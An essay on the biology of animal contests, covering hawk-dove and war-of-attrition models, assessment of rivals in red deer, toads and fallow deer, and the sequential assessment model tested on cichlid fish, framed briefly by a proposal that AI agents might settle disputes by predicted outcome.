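# Mutual assessment in animal contests, and what it implies for AI agents that settle disputes by predicted outcome

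## Why rivals that could fight often do not

An animal contest is a direct dispute between rivals over a resource that only one of them can hold, such as a mate, a territory, a shelter or a piece of food. Contests occur throughout the animal kingdom, and many end without a full fight. The rivals display, call or push for a while, and then one leaves. In some species, the one that leaves has compared its strength with its rival's and found that it is weaker. Biologists call this comparison mutual assessment. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that AI agents settle disputes in a similar way, by predicted outcome. The parties would accept the terms that a fight would probably have produced, without fighting. Biologists have spent some fifty years working out when animals do something similar and when they fight.

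The theory dates from the early 1970s. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) starts from the observation that a male who beats his rivals gains mates, rank or territory, and so passes on more of his genes. On that reasoning, natural selection should produce the most effective weapons possible and fights to the death. Yet male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

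The accepted explanation at the time was that animals held back because unrestrained fighting would injure too many of them and endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this relies on group selection, in which some groups survive at the expense of others, and which they thought effective only in rather special circumstances. Within a group, an animal that fought without restraint while its rivals held back would win more often and leave more offspring. An adequate explanation therefore had to show how restraint benefits the individual animal.

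Maynard Smith and Price tested the idea with a computer simulation. Two animals took turns to use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous one, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the rival. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. An uninjured animal also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy that a short contest saved. Maynard Smith and Price wrote five rules of behaviour and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. "Hawk" attacked until its rival retreated or an injury stopped it. "Mouse" never attacked and fled from any rival that did. "Retaliator" kept to conventional tactics but answered a dangerous move with another. "Bully" attacked but ran from a rival that kept hitting back. "Prober-Retaliator" behaved like Retaliator but occasionally attacked unprovoked.

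In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a Mouse averaged +19.5 because it left before it got hurt. Hawks would therefore become rarer. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29.0 points and a Hawk −18.1. Mouse did as well as Retaliator there, and no other rule did better. Holding back unless attacked could therefore spread through individual advantage alone.

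The result depended on the values they assumed, as Maynard Smith and Price acknowledged. If a single dangerous move had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, Hawk became stable, because the animal that struck first would usually end the contest with that blow. Hawk also did best if retreating unhurt was as bad for an animal as a serious injury, as it would be for one that fights only once in its life and has no other chance to breed.

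### The hawk-dove game

Behind the simulation lay a new concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, usually shortened to ESS. This is a rule of behaviour that no rare alternative can outcompete once nearly all the population follows it. To state it exactly, write E(J, I) for the average payoff to an animal that follows rule J against a rival that follows rule I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

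- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare J does worse than the majority; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well while it is rare but falls behind once its followers begin to meet each other.

Payoffs are measured in survival and reproduction. The animals need not calculate anything, because rules of behavior that lead to more offspring become more common. A "strategy" here is only a set of rules for what an animal will do in each situation it may face.

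The best-known application, the hawk-dove game, has two strategies. In a recollection published by Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said he invented it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were everyday political terms. The 1973 paper has a Hawk but no Dove, and the two-strategy payoff table appears in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). A hawk escalates, which means it moves to a more dangerous behaviour, and continues until it is injured or its rival retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its rival escalates. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left, where V is the value of winning and C is the cost of injury.

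| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks fight until one gets hurt, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. A hawk that meets a dove takes the resource, and the dove leaves without losing anything. Two doves compete by display, and each wins half the time.

If the loss from injury, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, a population of only hawks or only doves is unstable. A lone hawk among doves wins every contest, and a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average less than 0. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The mixture is stable when these averages are equal, which gives p = V/C. For V = 10 and C = 20, half the population plays hawk. If V is greater than C, the whole population plays hawk.

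V/C may be the share of animals that always escalate, or the share of contests in which each animal escalates. Either way, at V = 10 and C = 20, each animal averages 2.5 per contest, compared with 5 in a population of doves. A population of doves is not stable, however, because a hawk that appeared in it would average 10.

### The war of attrition

The hawk-dove table assumes that two doves can settle a dispute by display without losing much. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) examines that assumption. When two stags push against each other, the stronger one tends to win. But in a war of attrition, the rivals never touch and their displays reveal nothing about who would win a fight, so the winner is the one that keeps going longer.

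Each rival enters the contest with a limit on the time and energy it is prepared to spend. The contest ends when the rival with the lower limit reaches it. By then, both animals have spent that amount, and the one with the higher limit wins the prize.

No single fixed limit can be stable. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every animal gives up once it has lost 3 in the contest. Each wins half its contests and averages 5 − 3 = 2. An animal that held out a moment longer would win every time and average about 7, so limits would rise. Once they passed 5, the average animal would lose more than it gained, and one that left at once would do better by getting 0.

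The stable solution is for limits to vary at random. Maynard Smith looked for a spread of limits against which every possible limit earns the same average payoff, and found the exponential distribution

p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V),

where p(x) is the probability density of a limit of x. Its mean is V. An animal following it has the same chance of giving up at every moment, however long the contest has already lasted.

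With V = 10, then, the average limit is 10, and about 37 per cent of animals will accept a cost greater than the value of the prize. Costs already incurred are the same whatever the animal does next, and the chance that the rival leaves is just large enough to offset each small further cost on average. An animal that stays therefore expects neither to gain nor to lose by staying. Since the contest ends when either animal leaves, it lasts on average only half as long as a single limit. The mean cost is 5 to each rival, or 10 in total, which equals the value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so its average gain of 5 equals its average cost.

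Such animals need not starve, because V measures only the difference between winning and losing. When two birds want the same territory, V is the number of offspring the winner can expect there minus the number it would have raised in the next-best place. The contest uses up only the advantage of winning, and the loser still has its alternatives. Even so, the group as a whole would do better if contests ended quickly and at random.

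The model implies that a contestant should not reveal how long it intends to stay. A rival that learnt of a low limit could wait for it to run out, and announcing a high limit would not help, since any contestant could do so. Maynard Smith therefore expected displays of steady intensity and very variable length. He found both in M. J. A. Simpson's observations of Siamese fighting fish, in which the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. Geoff Parker's observations of dung flies also fit the theory. Males wait at cowpats for females, and their departure times follow the predicted curve, with early and late leavers having about equal mating success. But many males compete at once, so this is only an indirect test of a contest between two.

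Wars of attrition can also have solutions other than the exponential rule. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that there can be a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, in which the two sides follow different rules. Maynard Smith had already found two such solutions for contests in which the rivals can recognise a difference between them, such as which arrived first. A population can be stable if the first arrival always persists and the second always leaves at once, or if the roles are reversed. Neither animal wastes anything, and with V = 10 each averages 5 per contest instead of 0. The difference need not affect who would win a fight, and Maynard Smith compared this way of settling contests to tossing a coin.

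There is some evidence that animals settle contests by the rule "owner stays, intruder leaves". A male swallowtail butterfly that arrives on an occupied hilltop normally retreats from the owner without a long fight. The biologist Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, so that each had a history of ownership. When he released them together, they fought a long and damaging contest. However, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, newer models and fieldwork suggest that a population would not keep to such a simple rule. On this account, most owners win because they have already proved themselves in fights and place a higher value on the resource.

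### Strength, motivation and the decision to leave

Real rivals are seldom equal in fighting ability, which Parker named resource-holding potential (RHP) in 1974. An animal's RHP is its ability to win an all-out fight, as distinct from its willingness to fight one. Size and weapons contribute to it, as can circumstances such as a better foothold. Allen (2017), in *Resource Holding Potential*, distinguishes an animal's absolute RHP from its relative RHP, which is its ability compared with a particular opponent's. Only relative RHP gives the odds of winning.

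Maynard Smith and Parker added such odds to the hawk-dove game, and a rule for withdrawal follows from their payoffs. Suppose an animal faces a rival that will certainly fight, and only the loser of the fight pays C. If the animal leaves, it gets 0. If it fights, it gains V with probability x and loses C with probability 1 − x, for an average of xV − (1 − x)C. Fighting is worthwhile when that is greater than 0, or

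x > C/(V + C).

Good information about strength prevents a fight only when losing would be harmful enough. Suppose the prize is worth V = 10 and losing a fight does harm C = 20. An animal then needs better than a two-thirds chance of winning to gain on average by fighting. One with a 25 per cent chance would lose 12.5 on average, and should leave. If C is only 2, the threshold drops to one-sixth, and the same animal gains 1 on average by fighting. Its rival gains more, so they fight, even if both know which of them will probably win.

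When injury is serious enough, the rule implies that even the likely winner should give way to a rival that is certain to fight. At C = 20, this applies to an animal with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a "paradoxical" strategy, in which the stronger animal always leaves, could in principle be stable in a population, but they thought it unlikely in nature. The common-sense strategy, in which the weaker animal leaves, is stable whenever the paradoxical one is, and is more likely to evolve.

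The calculation also assumes that an animal loses nothing by leaving. If it forfeits an amount L when it leaves, the threshold becomes (C − L)/(V + C), which falls to zero when L equals C, the loss from being defeated. An animal in this position should fight however small its chance of winning. Some male fig wasps, which fight to the death, are close to this position.

Strength affects x and motivation affects V, and either can change without the other. A hungry animal has no better chance of winning than a fed one of the same build, but it has more to gain from a meal. At C = 20, an animal with a 25 per cent chance of winning should fight if the resource is worth more than 60 to it. Since the two rivals may value the resource differently, Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, lists four variables that may matter in a contest: the RHP of each contestant and the value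 of the resource to each. The animal that stays longest may be stronger or just more motivated. Researchers studying behaviour once tended to explain everything by motivation, and Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled having to point out that lack of motivation was not why an antelope killed by a cheetah had failed to escape.

The link between high stakes and severe fighting is hard to confirm in the field. Male red grouse that fail to get a territory in autumn usually die in the winter, and more aggressive males get larger territories, so the theory predicts severe fighting. But Maynard Smith and Parker saw no obvious increase in the risk of injury to aggressive males, and admitted they did not know what kept aggression from rising indefinitely.

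The argument so far assumes that animals know the odds. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled what happens when they do not, using a population of large and small animals. Each contestant judged whether its rival was larger, equal or smaller, and was wrong one time in three. They assumed that the larger animal always won an escalated fight. The rule "escalate if the rival seems smaller, display if it seems larger" remained stable for any ratio of C to V between about 0.2 and 18. Rough judgement is therefore good enough to support the rule over a very wide range of stakes. Fights can still occur, because two rivals may each judge the other to be smaller.

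They distinguished misreading a difference between rivals from relying on one that predicts the winner poorly. If two animals accurately measure their difference in horn size, for instance, their contest can end peacefully even if horn size is a poor guide to who would win, because both see the same difference and act on it. Fights become likely when animals misread the difference and so disagree about who has the advantage. An animal may also exploit its rival's assessment by bluffing, or signalling more strength than it has. In the model, bluffing spreads if rivals cannot detect it, but selection then favours animals that can.

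Rivals may also learn their odds of winning as they fight. In a last model, Maynard Smith and Parker had two animals contest a prize worth 10 in up to five rounds, like rams butting heads. The loser of each round suffered damage, which doubled from 1 in the first round to 16 in the fifth, and could then leave or go on. If the stronger animal always won a round, one defeat was enough to show the loser that it was weaker, and the stable rule was to leave at once. If the stronger won only 70 per cent of rounds, the stable rule was to leave after losing the third. Between equals, a defeat carried no information, and the stable population was a mixture in which 28 per cent left after one lost round and 72 per cent held out for four. The weaker the evidence from each round, the more damage an animal should accept before it gives up. The later sequential assessment model builds on the same idea,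 with rivals comparing strength repeatedly until one is sure enough that it is weaker.

### Judging the rival or reaching a limit

Most contests end because the loser decides to stop, and injury seldom forces it to. In *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, Briffa and Elwood (2009) divide models of that decision by the information the loser uses. Under self-assessment, an animal gives up when its own accumulated costs reach a limit, without any information about its rival. In the energetic war of attrition, which is one such model, the limit is on energy. Under mutual assessment, an animal decides whether to give up by comparing its own fighting ability, or resource-holding potential (RHP), with its rival's.

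Mutual assessment can produce the same winner as self-assessment with much less fighting. Suppose one animal can use up to 4 units of energy on a fight, its rival can use up to 10, and both use energy at the same rate. Under self-assessment, the weaker animal leaves after each has used 4 units. Under mutual assessment, it might recognise that it is outmatched and leave after each has used 1, which would save both animals three-quarters of the energy. Briffa and Elwood accept that selection might be expected to favour mutual assessment for this reason, but add that some animals may lack the cognitive abilities it requires.

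Researchers have mostly tried to tell self-assessment from mutual assessment by how long contests last. If the stronger animal in the example had a limit of 40, a self-assessing loser would still leave at 4, because its own limit is the same, but a loser that compares strengths should notice the larger difference and leave sooner. If assessment is mutual, then, contests should be shortest between the most unequal rivals. Many early researchers looked for this pattern and took it as proof of mutual assessment. In 2003 Phillip Taylor and Robert Elwood showed with simulations that the pattern can arise without any comparison, because very unequal pairs tend to contain very weak losers, which reach their own limits quickly.

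Taylor and Elwood proposed looking at the winner's strength separately, as in the example. Briffa and Elwood found that this is not conclusive either, because a stronger rival may inflict more damage and drive the loser to its limit sooner. They recommended also studying the course of the fight, including whether the rivals match each other's actions and whether the intensity rises or falls within each stage. The Oxford University Press summary states more confidently that most species use at least some mutual assessment before a physical fight.

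Even when the weaker animal nearly always gives way, the rivals may not have assessed each other. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, in American Scientist, describes contests between male damselflies with unequal fat reserves, which indicate strength in these insects. The weaker male gave way in more than 90 per cent of the encounters, as one would expect if each had assessed the other. Mutual assessment would also predict shorter contests between unequal males, but the biologist Marden did not find this. The losers may have left simply because they reached their own limits first.

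## Red deer and toads: judging a rival by its call

An animal that leaves a dispute because it is weaker needs a way to judge its rival's strength before they fight. The best-known candidate is the roar of the red deer stag. During the rut, the autumn breeding season, stags try to hold groups of females, or harems, and roar at one another day and night. The biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied them on the Isle of Rum in Scotland over the four ruts from 1974 to 1977. In 1979 they proposed that stags use roaring contests to judge each other's fighting ability.

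Stags have good reason to avoid fights. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues found in *The logical stag* (1979) that up to 6 per cent of rutting stags on Rum are permanently injured each year. Clutton-Brock adds in *The Functions of Antlers* (1982) that about a quarter show some damage each rut, including broken antlers. A rutting stag fights only about five times in three weeks, according to Wildlife Online's *Red Deer Breeding Biology*, so the risk of permanent injury in any one fight is about 1 per cent. But a stag that faced a 6 per cent risk in each of five ruts would have about a 27 per cent chance of permanent injury. In two samples of Russian red deer, 13 and 29 per cent of adult male deaths occurred during the rut.

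The gains are also large, because stags that fight more successfully leave more offspring. Clutton-Brock and colleagues found this among stags of the same age as well as between age groups. Stags fought most often and most intensely where they had most to gain, and they tended to avoid rivals they were unlikely to beat. The hawk-dove game with unequal odds predicts roughly this pattern, since an animal should accept a lower chance of winning when the prize is worth more. To avoid stronger rivals, stags must also have some way of telling which ones are likely to beat them.

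Clutton-Brock found no firm evidence that stags judge rivals by their antlers. Mature stags on Rum did not consistently avoid rivals with larger antlers. Heavier stags tend to have heavier antlers, so any link between antlers and winning may only reflect body weight. When another researcher removed the antlers of every stag in an enclosed group, the stags' dominance ranks did not change. Antlers also stay the same size throughout the rut, while a stag's fighting ability changes from week to week, so a stag that judged its rivals mainly by their antlers would make many mistakes.

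### Roaring, walking and fighting

An encounter usually begins when one stag approaches another's harem, or when two harems come close together. The stags stand apart and take turns roaring. Wildlife Online describes exchanges that last an hour or more, with the rate gradually rising to three or more roars a minute. Many challengers back down at this stage. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, a paper on human facial expressions, cites Clutton-Brock and Albon for the estimate that roaring settles about half of these disputes.

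If neither stag leaves, they may begin a parallel walk, strutting stiffly side by side, a couple of metres apart, for a few seconds to several minutes. They often stop to roar or thrash the vegetation with their antlers. At this distance each can see the other's size and condition, and either can still withdraw.

If neither stag withdraws, they turn, lock antlers and push. Each tries to throw the other off balance or injure it, and the fight can last several minutes. It typically ends when one stag chases the other away, and the winner sometimes tries to wound the loser's flanks or rump as it flees. Stags therefore go through the safest stages first, although an hour of roaring uses up time and energy for both.

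### Why roaring rate might show condition

In a 2016 interview with Hari Sridhar, Clutton-Brock explained why he expected roaring to be honest. Stags on Rum do not feed while competing for harems and become exhausted as the rut goes on. Roaring several times a minute, day and night, takes effort that a weak or exhausted stag cannot keep up. Red deer fight by pushing, which depends on the same strength and muscle condition, so a stag that can still roar often can probably still fight well.

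Roaring takes considerable effort. Science Musings (1988), a popular science column, gives a typical rate of two roars a minute around the clock, or nearly 2,900 a day. Stags may lose a fifth to a third of their body weight in a fortnight of intense activity.

Clutton-Brock and Albon counted roars in the field and recorded which stag prevailed. A team of four divided the 24 hours between them so they could also observe at night. They also played recorded roars to stags. Playback separates a rival's sound from its appearance and smell, so any response must be to the call. The deer did not respond well to recordings without enough bass, so the researchers carried large loudspeakers, amplifiers and car or lorry batteries onto the hillside. They concluded from the observations and playbacks that stags use roaring to assess each other when neither is obviously larger.

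Changes in roaring over the rut are part of the evidence that it is linked to condition. Roars are loudest and most frequent early on, and they weaken as the stags tire. A stag that loses a fight and gives up his harem stops roaring almost entirely, but he then has no females to defend, so the drop could reflect lower motivation as well as lower strength. Testosterone falls over the same period and may affect both. The 1979 study also left open whether stags attend to the average roaring rate, the highest rate or the number of roars in each bout.

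### How a roar indicates size

Later researchers looked at the sound of each roar. *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?* (Garcia, Charlton and colleagues, 2013) describes the two main parts of a mammal's call. The rate at which the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), which strengthens certain frequencies, called resonance frequencies or formants. Pitch and formants can vary independently, as when a person sings different vowels on one note.

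Formants depend on the length of the vocal tract. In a uniform tube closed at one end, neighbouring resonances are c/(2L) apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. With c at about 350 metres per second, a 50-centimetre tube has resonances 350 hertz apart, and a 70-centimetre tube has them 250 hertz apart. A real vocal tract has a less regular shape, but a longer one still produces lower and more closely spaced formants. Larger animals normally have longer vocal tracts, so low formants usually indicate a large animal.

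Red deer complicate this, because a stag can lengthen its vocal tract. *Roaring High and Low*, a study of Iberian red deer, explains that Scottish stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone while they roar. If only one stag did this, it would sound larger than it was. But the larynx can drop only to a certain point, and if every stag lowers it that far, the lowest formants again depend on body size.

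Reby and McComb, in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, tested this on a large collection of roars from free-ranging stags. The lowest formants in a roar decreased as the caller's weight and age increased, and stags with lower formants had markedly higher reproductive success. Pitch was less informative. Young stags had higher voices than adults, but heavier adults did not have deeper voices than lighter adults.

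Stags also respond to the difference. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues altered the formants of recorded roars to imitate callers of different sizes. When the formants indicated a larger caller, stags paid more attention, roared back more and extended their own vocal tracts further when they replied.

Garcia and colleagues used a similar method to test pitch. In Richmond Park in London, they placed a loudspeaker 40 to 70 metres from a stag with a harem and played two bouts of roars from an unfamiliar male. They made versions of each recording with median pitches of 70, 100, 130 and 160 hertz, which cover the natural range, and left everything else unchanged. Eight stags each heard all four versions, making 32 trials. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker every time, roared back in 30 trials and approached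 in 16, but pitch had no significant effect on any response. With only eight stags, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Even so, the results fit the acoustic evidence. Stags respond to the feature that indicates an adult's size and show no clear response to pitch, which does not indicate it.

Body weight affects which stag wins, but a large stag that has gone weeks without feeding still has a long vocal tract, so its formants would still indicate a large body. If roaring rate does fall with exhaustion, a rival could use formants to judge size and roaring rate to judge current condition.

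### Toads and index signals

Male common toads also judge rivals by their calls. A male clings to a female's back, and other males try to push him off. In experiments published in 1978, Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced the defending male with a rubber band through his mouth and played either deep or high-pitched croaks when another male attacked. Larger toads have deeper croaks, and attackers were less persistent when they heard deep croaks. The defender's actual size also affected the attacks, so attackers did not rely on the croak alone.

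The toad's croak and the formants of a stag's roar are index signals, which are hard to fake because they physically depend on the quality they show. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review of theories of honest signalling, describes how the biologist Enquist distinguished signals that vary through performance from those that vary through choice, and gave toads and stags as examples of performance. An animal's body limits its performance, but when an animal can choose freely between signals, something else has to keep it honest.

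An index signal differs from what Amotz Zahavi called a handicap, which is honest because giving it lowers the sender's fitness, meaning its survival or reproduction. In his interview with Sridhar, Clutton-Brock said he had explained roaring by a constraint, and he contrasted this with Zahavi's view. The two explanations can overlap. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* covers both in one theory and finds that an honest signal can leave its sender's fitness almost unchanged, provided that faking it would lower fitness enough. A stag with a long vocal tract may lose little fitness by producing low formants that a small stag could match only with a different body.

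Calling rate is weaker evidence about a rival than formants or, in toads, pitch, because an animal can call below its maximum rate and speed up when it has more reason to. *Chorus Size Shapes Calling Effort in the Asiatic Toad (Bufo gargarizans)* reports that males of this species, a relative of the common toad, called substantially more often in larger choruses, but the pitch of their calls did not detectably change. A high rate may therefore show that a male is strong, that competition is intense, or both. It is good evidence of strength only when the callers are near their limits.

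### Fallow deer that call at the same rate

If rivals compare calling rates, winners should call more than losers. Jennings, Elwood and colleagues tested this on fallow deer in Phoenix Park, Dublin, in *Vocal rate as an assessment process during fallow deer contests* (2012). Males groan during contests, but not while their antlers are locked. The researchers filmed 51 fights among 42 males and counted each male's groans while the two rivals were not in contact.

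Winners averaged 3.8 groans a minute and losers 5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each male groaned more when his opponent did. That could be part of an exchange of information, but it also fits self-assessment, because in some self-assessment models rivals match each other's rate until one reaches its limit.

Jennings and colleagues concluded that each male responded to his opponent without comparing the opponent with himself, which they called "opponent-only" assessment. Contests lasted longer when the winner had a lower dominance rank, as they should if losers take longer to give up against weaker opponents. The loser's own rank had no detectable effect on contest length, although both ranks should matter under mutual assessment.

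The evidence against comparison is inconclusive, however, because the sample contained only contests that had reached a fight. If badly outmatched males had already left after hearing their rivals groan, the remaining pairs would be unusually closely matched, and winners and losers might well groan at similar rates. The researchers thought the stage of the contest should not matter in theory, because most models of assessment allow the same actions throughout.

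The researchers acknowledge that their results for winners also give some support to the idea that males compare themselves with their rivals. Winners groaned more when they ranked higher and when the loser ranked lower. The two effects were equal in size in the fitted model, so a winner's groaning increased with the gap in rank between him and his opponent. But the researchers had expected that, under mutual assessment, evenly matched males would call the most.

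Jennings and colleagues also questioned the case for mutual assessment in red deer. Its supporters have cited the finding that winning stags roared more than losers. But the sequential assessment model, in which rivals compare strength repeatedly, predicts that each will signal at a steady rate because this makes comparison easier, and stags do not. Roaring contests may instead be tests of endurance that end when one stag is too tired to keep up.

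The parallel walk has similar problems as evidence for assessment. In *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer* (2003), Jennings and colleagues found no evidence that male fallow deer use it to display their bodies or antlers. Fights with a parallel walk were no shorter or less dangerous than fights without one. The walk often came after a bout of fighting, and the eventual loser was more likely to start it. Contests with a walk also ended more often without a clear winner. The walk may give a male time to decide whether to continue, or a way to stop without losing rank. Red deer may use it differently.

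Fallow deer calls can still be informative. Alan McElligott, Elodie Briefer and Elisabetta Vannoni followed males through four consecutive breeding seasons for *Honest deer every year* (2010), and found that the sound of a male's groans changed from year to year with his age and dominance rank. A rival might therefore learn more from the sound of a male's groans than from how often he groans.

### What playback can show

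Playback experiments give the strongest evidence that stags and toads use calls to judge rivals. The researcher changes only one feature of the call, so a difference in response shows that the listener detects that feature and acts on it. But it does not show that the listener compares the caller's strength with its own.

Suppose two stags have fighting abilities of 4 and 10, and both hear a roar that indicates a rival with an ability of 7. If they compare themselves with the caller, the first should be more willing to leave than the second. If they judge only the caller, they should respond alike. Under either rule, both stags could react more strongly to a roar indicating 9 than to one indicating 5, so an experiment that changes only the roar cannot distinguish the two rules.

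In the Richmond Park pitch experiment, Garcia and colleagues compared each stag's response to one version of the roar with its responses to the others. This comparison is sensitive to the effect of a change in the call, but it does not account for whether the listener was strong or weak. A clearer test of mutual assessment would be to play the same range of roars to stags known to differ in fighting ability.

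It would also have to measure withdrawal. The responses Garcia and colleagues recorded were looking, approaching and roaring back. Stags in the formant experiment roared more at a larger-sounding rival because they treated it as a more serious threat, which is different from accepting that they would lose. Playback also cannot reproduce the later stages of a contest, when stags walk side by side and lock antlers, and many stags make their final decision in those stages.

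## Cichlid fish: learning who is stronger during a fight

A stag that locks antlers with a rival learns how hard the rival can push, which it could not learn from a roar. Fighting can therefore give an animal better information about its chances, but each further round uses energy and may cause injury. The sequential assessment model, which the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983 and extended in 1987, describes how long an animal should keep fighting to get that information. Several tests of the model have used cichlids, a family of freshwater fish whose males fight in a fairly fixed sequence.

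Parker and Rubenstein (1981) anticipated the model in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. They analysed contests in which an animal can learn about its rival only during the contest, and loses some fitness by doing so. They found that selection favours short contests when fighting lowers fitness a lot relative to the value of the prize, when animals can learn a lot about fighting ability from a single round, and when the rivals are very unequal.

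They also worked out which animal should leave when rivals differ in both strength and motivation. If an animal values the resource at V and loses K per minute of fighting, its losses equal the resource's value after V/K minutes. The animal with the lower V/K should retreat. Suppose one animal values a territory at 10 and loses 2 a minute, while its rival values it at 6 and loses 1 a minute. The first animal's losses reach the territory's value to it after 5 minutes and the second's after 6, so the first should leave, even though it values the territory more.

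### Sampling a rival's strength

Enquist and Leimar treated a fight as a series of exchanges, such as a display or a blow from each side. Let d be the true difference in fighting ability between an animal and its rival, so that d is positive for the stronger animal and negative for the weaker one. Neither animal knows d. Each exchange gives it one noisy sample,

x = d + e,

where e is a random error that may make the animal seem stronger or weaker than it is. The animal then averages its samples. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, compare this to estimating a mean in statistics. If a single sample has a typical error of s, the average of n samples has a standard error of s/√n. Four samples halve the error, and 100 reduce it to a tenth.

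*Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid* (Daigle, 2001) describes a contest under the model. Before the first exchange, an animal that has never fought can only assume that it and its rival are equal, while one that has fought before has some idea of how it compares with the rest of the population. After each exchange, the animal updates its average estimate of how it compares with its rival and checks that average against a giving-up line. It stays for another exchange if the average is above the line and leaves if it is below, so the loser alone decides when the fight ends.

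Daigle illustrates this with a contest of 24 exchanges, in which both animals' estimates fluctuate until one falls below the line. Each animal makes its own errors, so the two estimates are not exact opposites, and for a time both animals may estimate that they are the stronger.

### The giving-up line

The giving-up line starts far below zero and rises towards it as the fight goes on. After one exchange, the average is unreliable, so only a very bad result justifies leaving. After many exchanges, even a slightly negative average is good evidence that the animal is weaker.

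The height of the line reflects two possible mistakes. An animal that leaves too readily may give up a prize it would have won, while one that stays too long suffers more harm in a fight it will lose. In the model, natural selection sets the line at an evolutionarily stable level.

A simplified example shows how the length of a fight depends on the difference in strength. Suppose each sample has a typical error of 1, and an animal leaves when its average is at least two standard errors below zero. The threshold after n exchanges is then −2/√n, which is −2 after one exchange, −1.41 after two and −1.15 after three. If an animal's first three samples are −1.6, −0.8 and −1.5, its average is −1.6 after the first exchange, −1.2 after the second and −1.3 after the third, so it leaves after the third.

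If the errors cancel out, the weaker animal's average equals the true difference in strength, d, and it reaches the line after 4/d² exchanges. Halving the difference therefore makes the fight four times as long. A difference of 1 takes 4 exchanges, 0.5 takes 16, and 0.25 takes 64. Real errors don't cancel exactly, so some fights would be much shorter or longer.

The stronger animal can also leave by mistake, more often when the rivals are close in strength. Its first sample falls below −2 in about one in 700 fights if its true advantage is 1, and in about one in 80 if its advantage is 0.25.

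*Sequential assessment*, a University of Maryland lecture summary, lists longer fights over more valuable resources among the model's predictions. An animal that leaves by mistake loses more when the resource is valuable, so it should require stronger evidence before it gives up. In the simplified example, a more valuable resource might raise the criterion for giving up from two standard errors to three, which would make every fight more than twice as long.

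| Difference in strength | Exchanges at two standard errors | Exchanges at three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 144 |

Later versions of the model also allow rivals to value the resource differently. The animal that values it more should have a lower line and stay longer on the same evidence. A weaker but hungrier animal will then sometimes win because its rival has an unlucky run of samples and leaves first.

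As Daigle points out, the model also implies that fighting an equal is harder on an animal than fighting a stronger rival. In the example, an animal that is weaker by 1 leaves after about 4 exchanges, while one that is weaker by 0.25 stays for about 64. Under pure self-assessment, a losing animal fights up to its own limit in either case.

### Why fights fall into phases

The original model had only one kind of exchange, but real fights have several and usually begin with the safest. House crickets, for example, lash each other with their antennae before they kick, charge or wrestle. Enquist, Leimar and colleagues therefore extended the model to contests with several behaviours, which differ in how much energy and risk they involve and how much a fighter learns from them about who is stronger.

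Another simplified calculation suggests why an animal might start with the behaviour that takes less energy. Suppose a display has an error of 2 and takes 0.1 units of energy from each rival, while a bout of wrestling has an error of 0.5 and takes 1 unit. Under the two-standard-error rule, rivals that differ by 2 need four displays, which take 0.4 units from each of them, less than one bout of wrestling. Rivals that differ by only 0.5 would need 64 displays, which take 6.4 units, but just four bouts of wrestling, which take 4. The animals do not know at the start how different they are, so they can save energy by displaying first and wrestling only if the displays do not settle the matter.

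The extended model predicts that a fight will have one or more phases, each with its own behaviours, and that rivals will perform those behaviours at a constant rate within each phase. The phases should follow the same pattern whatever the difference in strength, because neither animal knows that difference in advance. Very unequal rivals should stop at an early phase, while evenly matched ones go on to the later, more dangerous phases.

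These predictions are more specific than the prediction that unequal rivals have short fights. But Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that theorists have not conclusively explained when and why contests divide into clear phases, and that contests in some species do not.

### Fights between male *Nannacara*

The main test of the extended model used *Nannacara anomala*, a small South American cichlid. In a group, one male dominates several others, and each male's rank depends on his success in fights. Two males begin a fight by displaying their flanks to each other. They may then beat their tails, which pushes water against the rival's body, and finally grip each other by the mouth and wrestle.

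In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) paired males that differed markedly in weight. The smaller the difference, the longer the males fought, and the more likely they were to go from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Weight predicted the winner very well, yet the lighter fish did not always leave at once. The model can explain this delay if a fish cannot judge its rival's weight accurately at first and has to build up an estimate.

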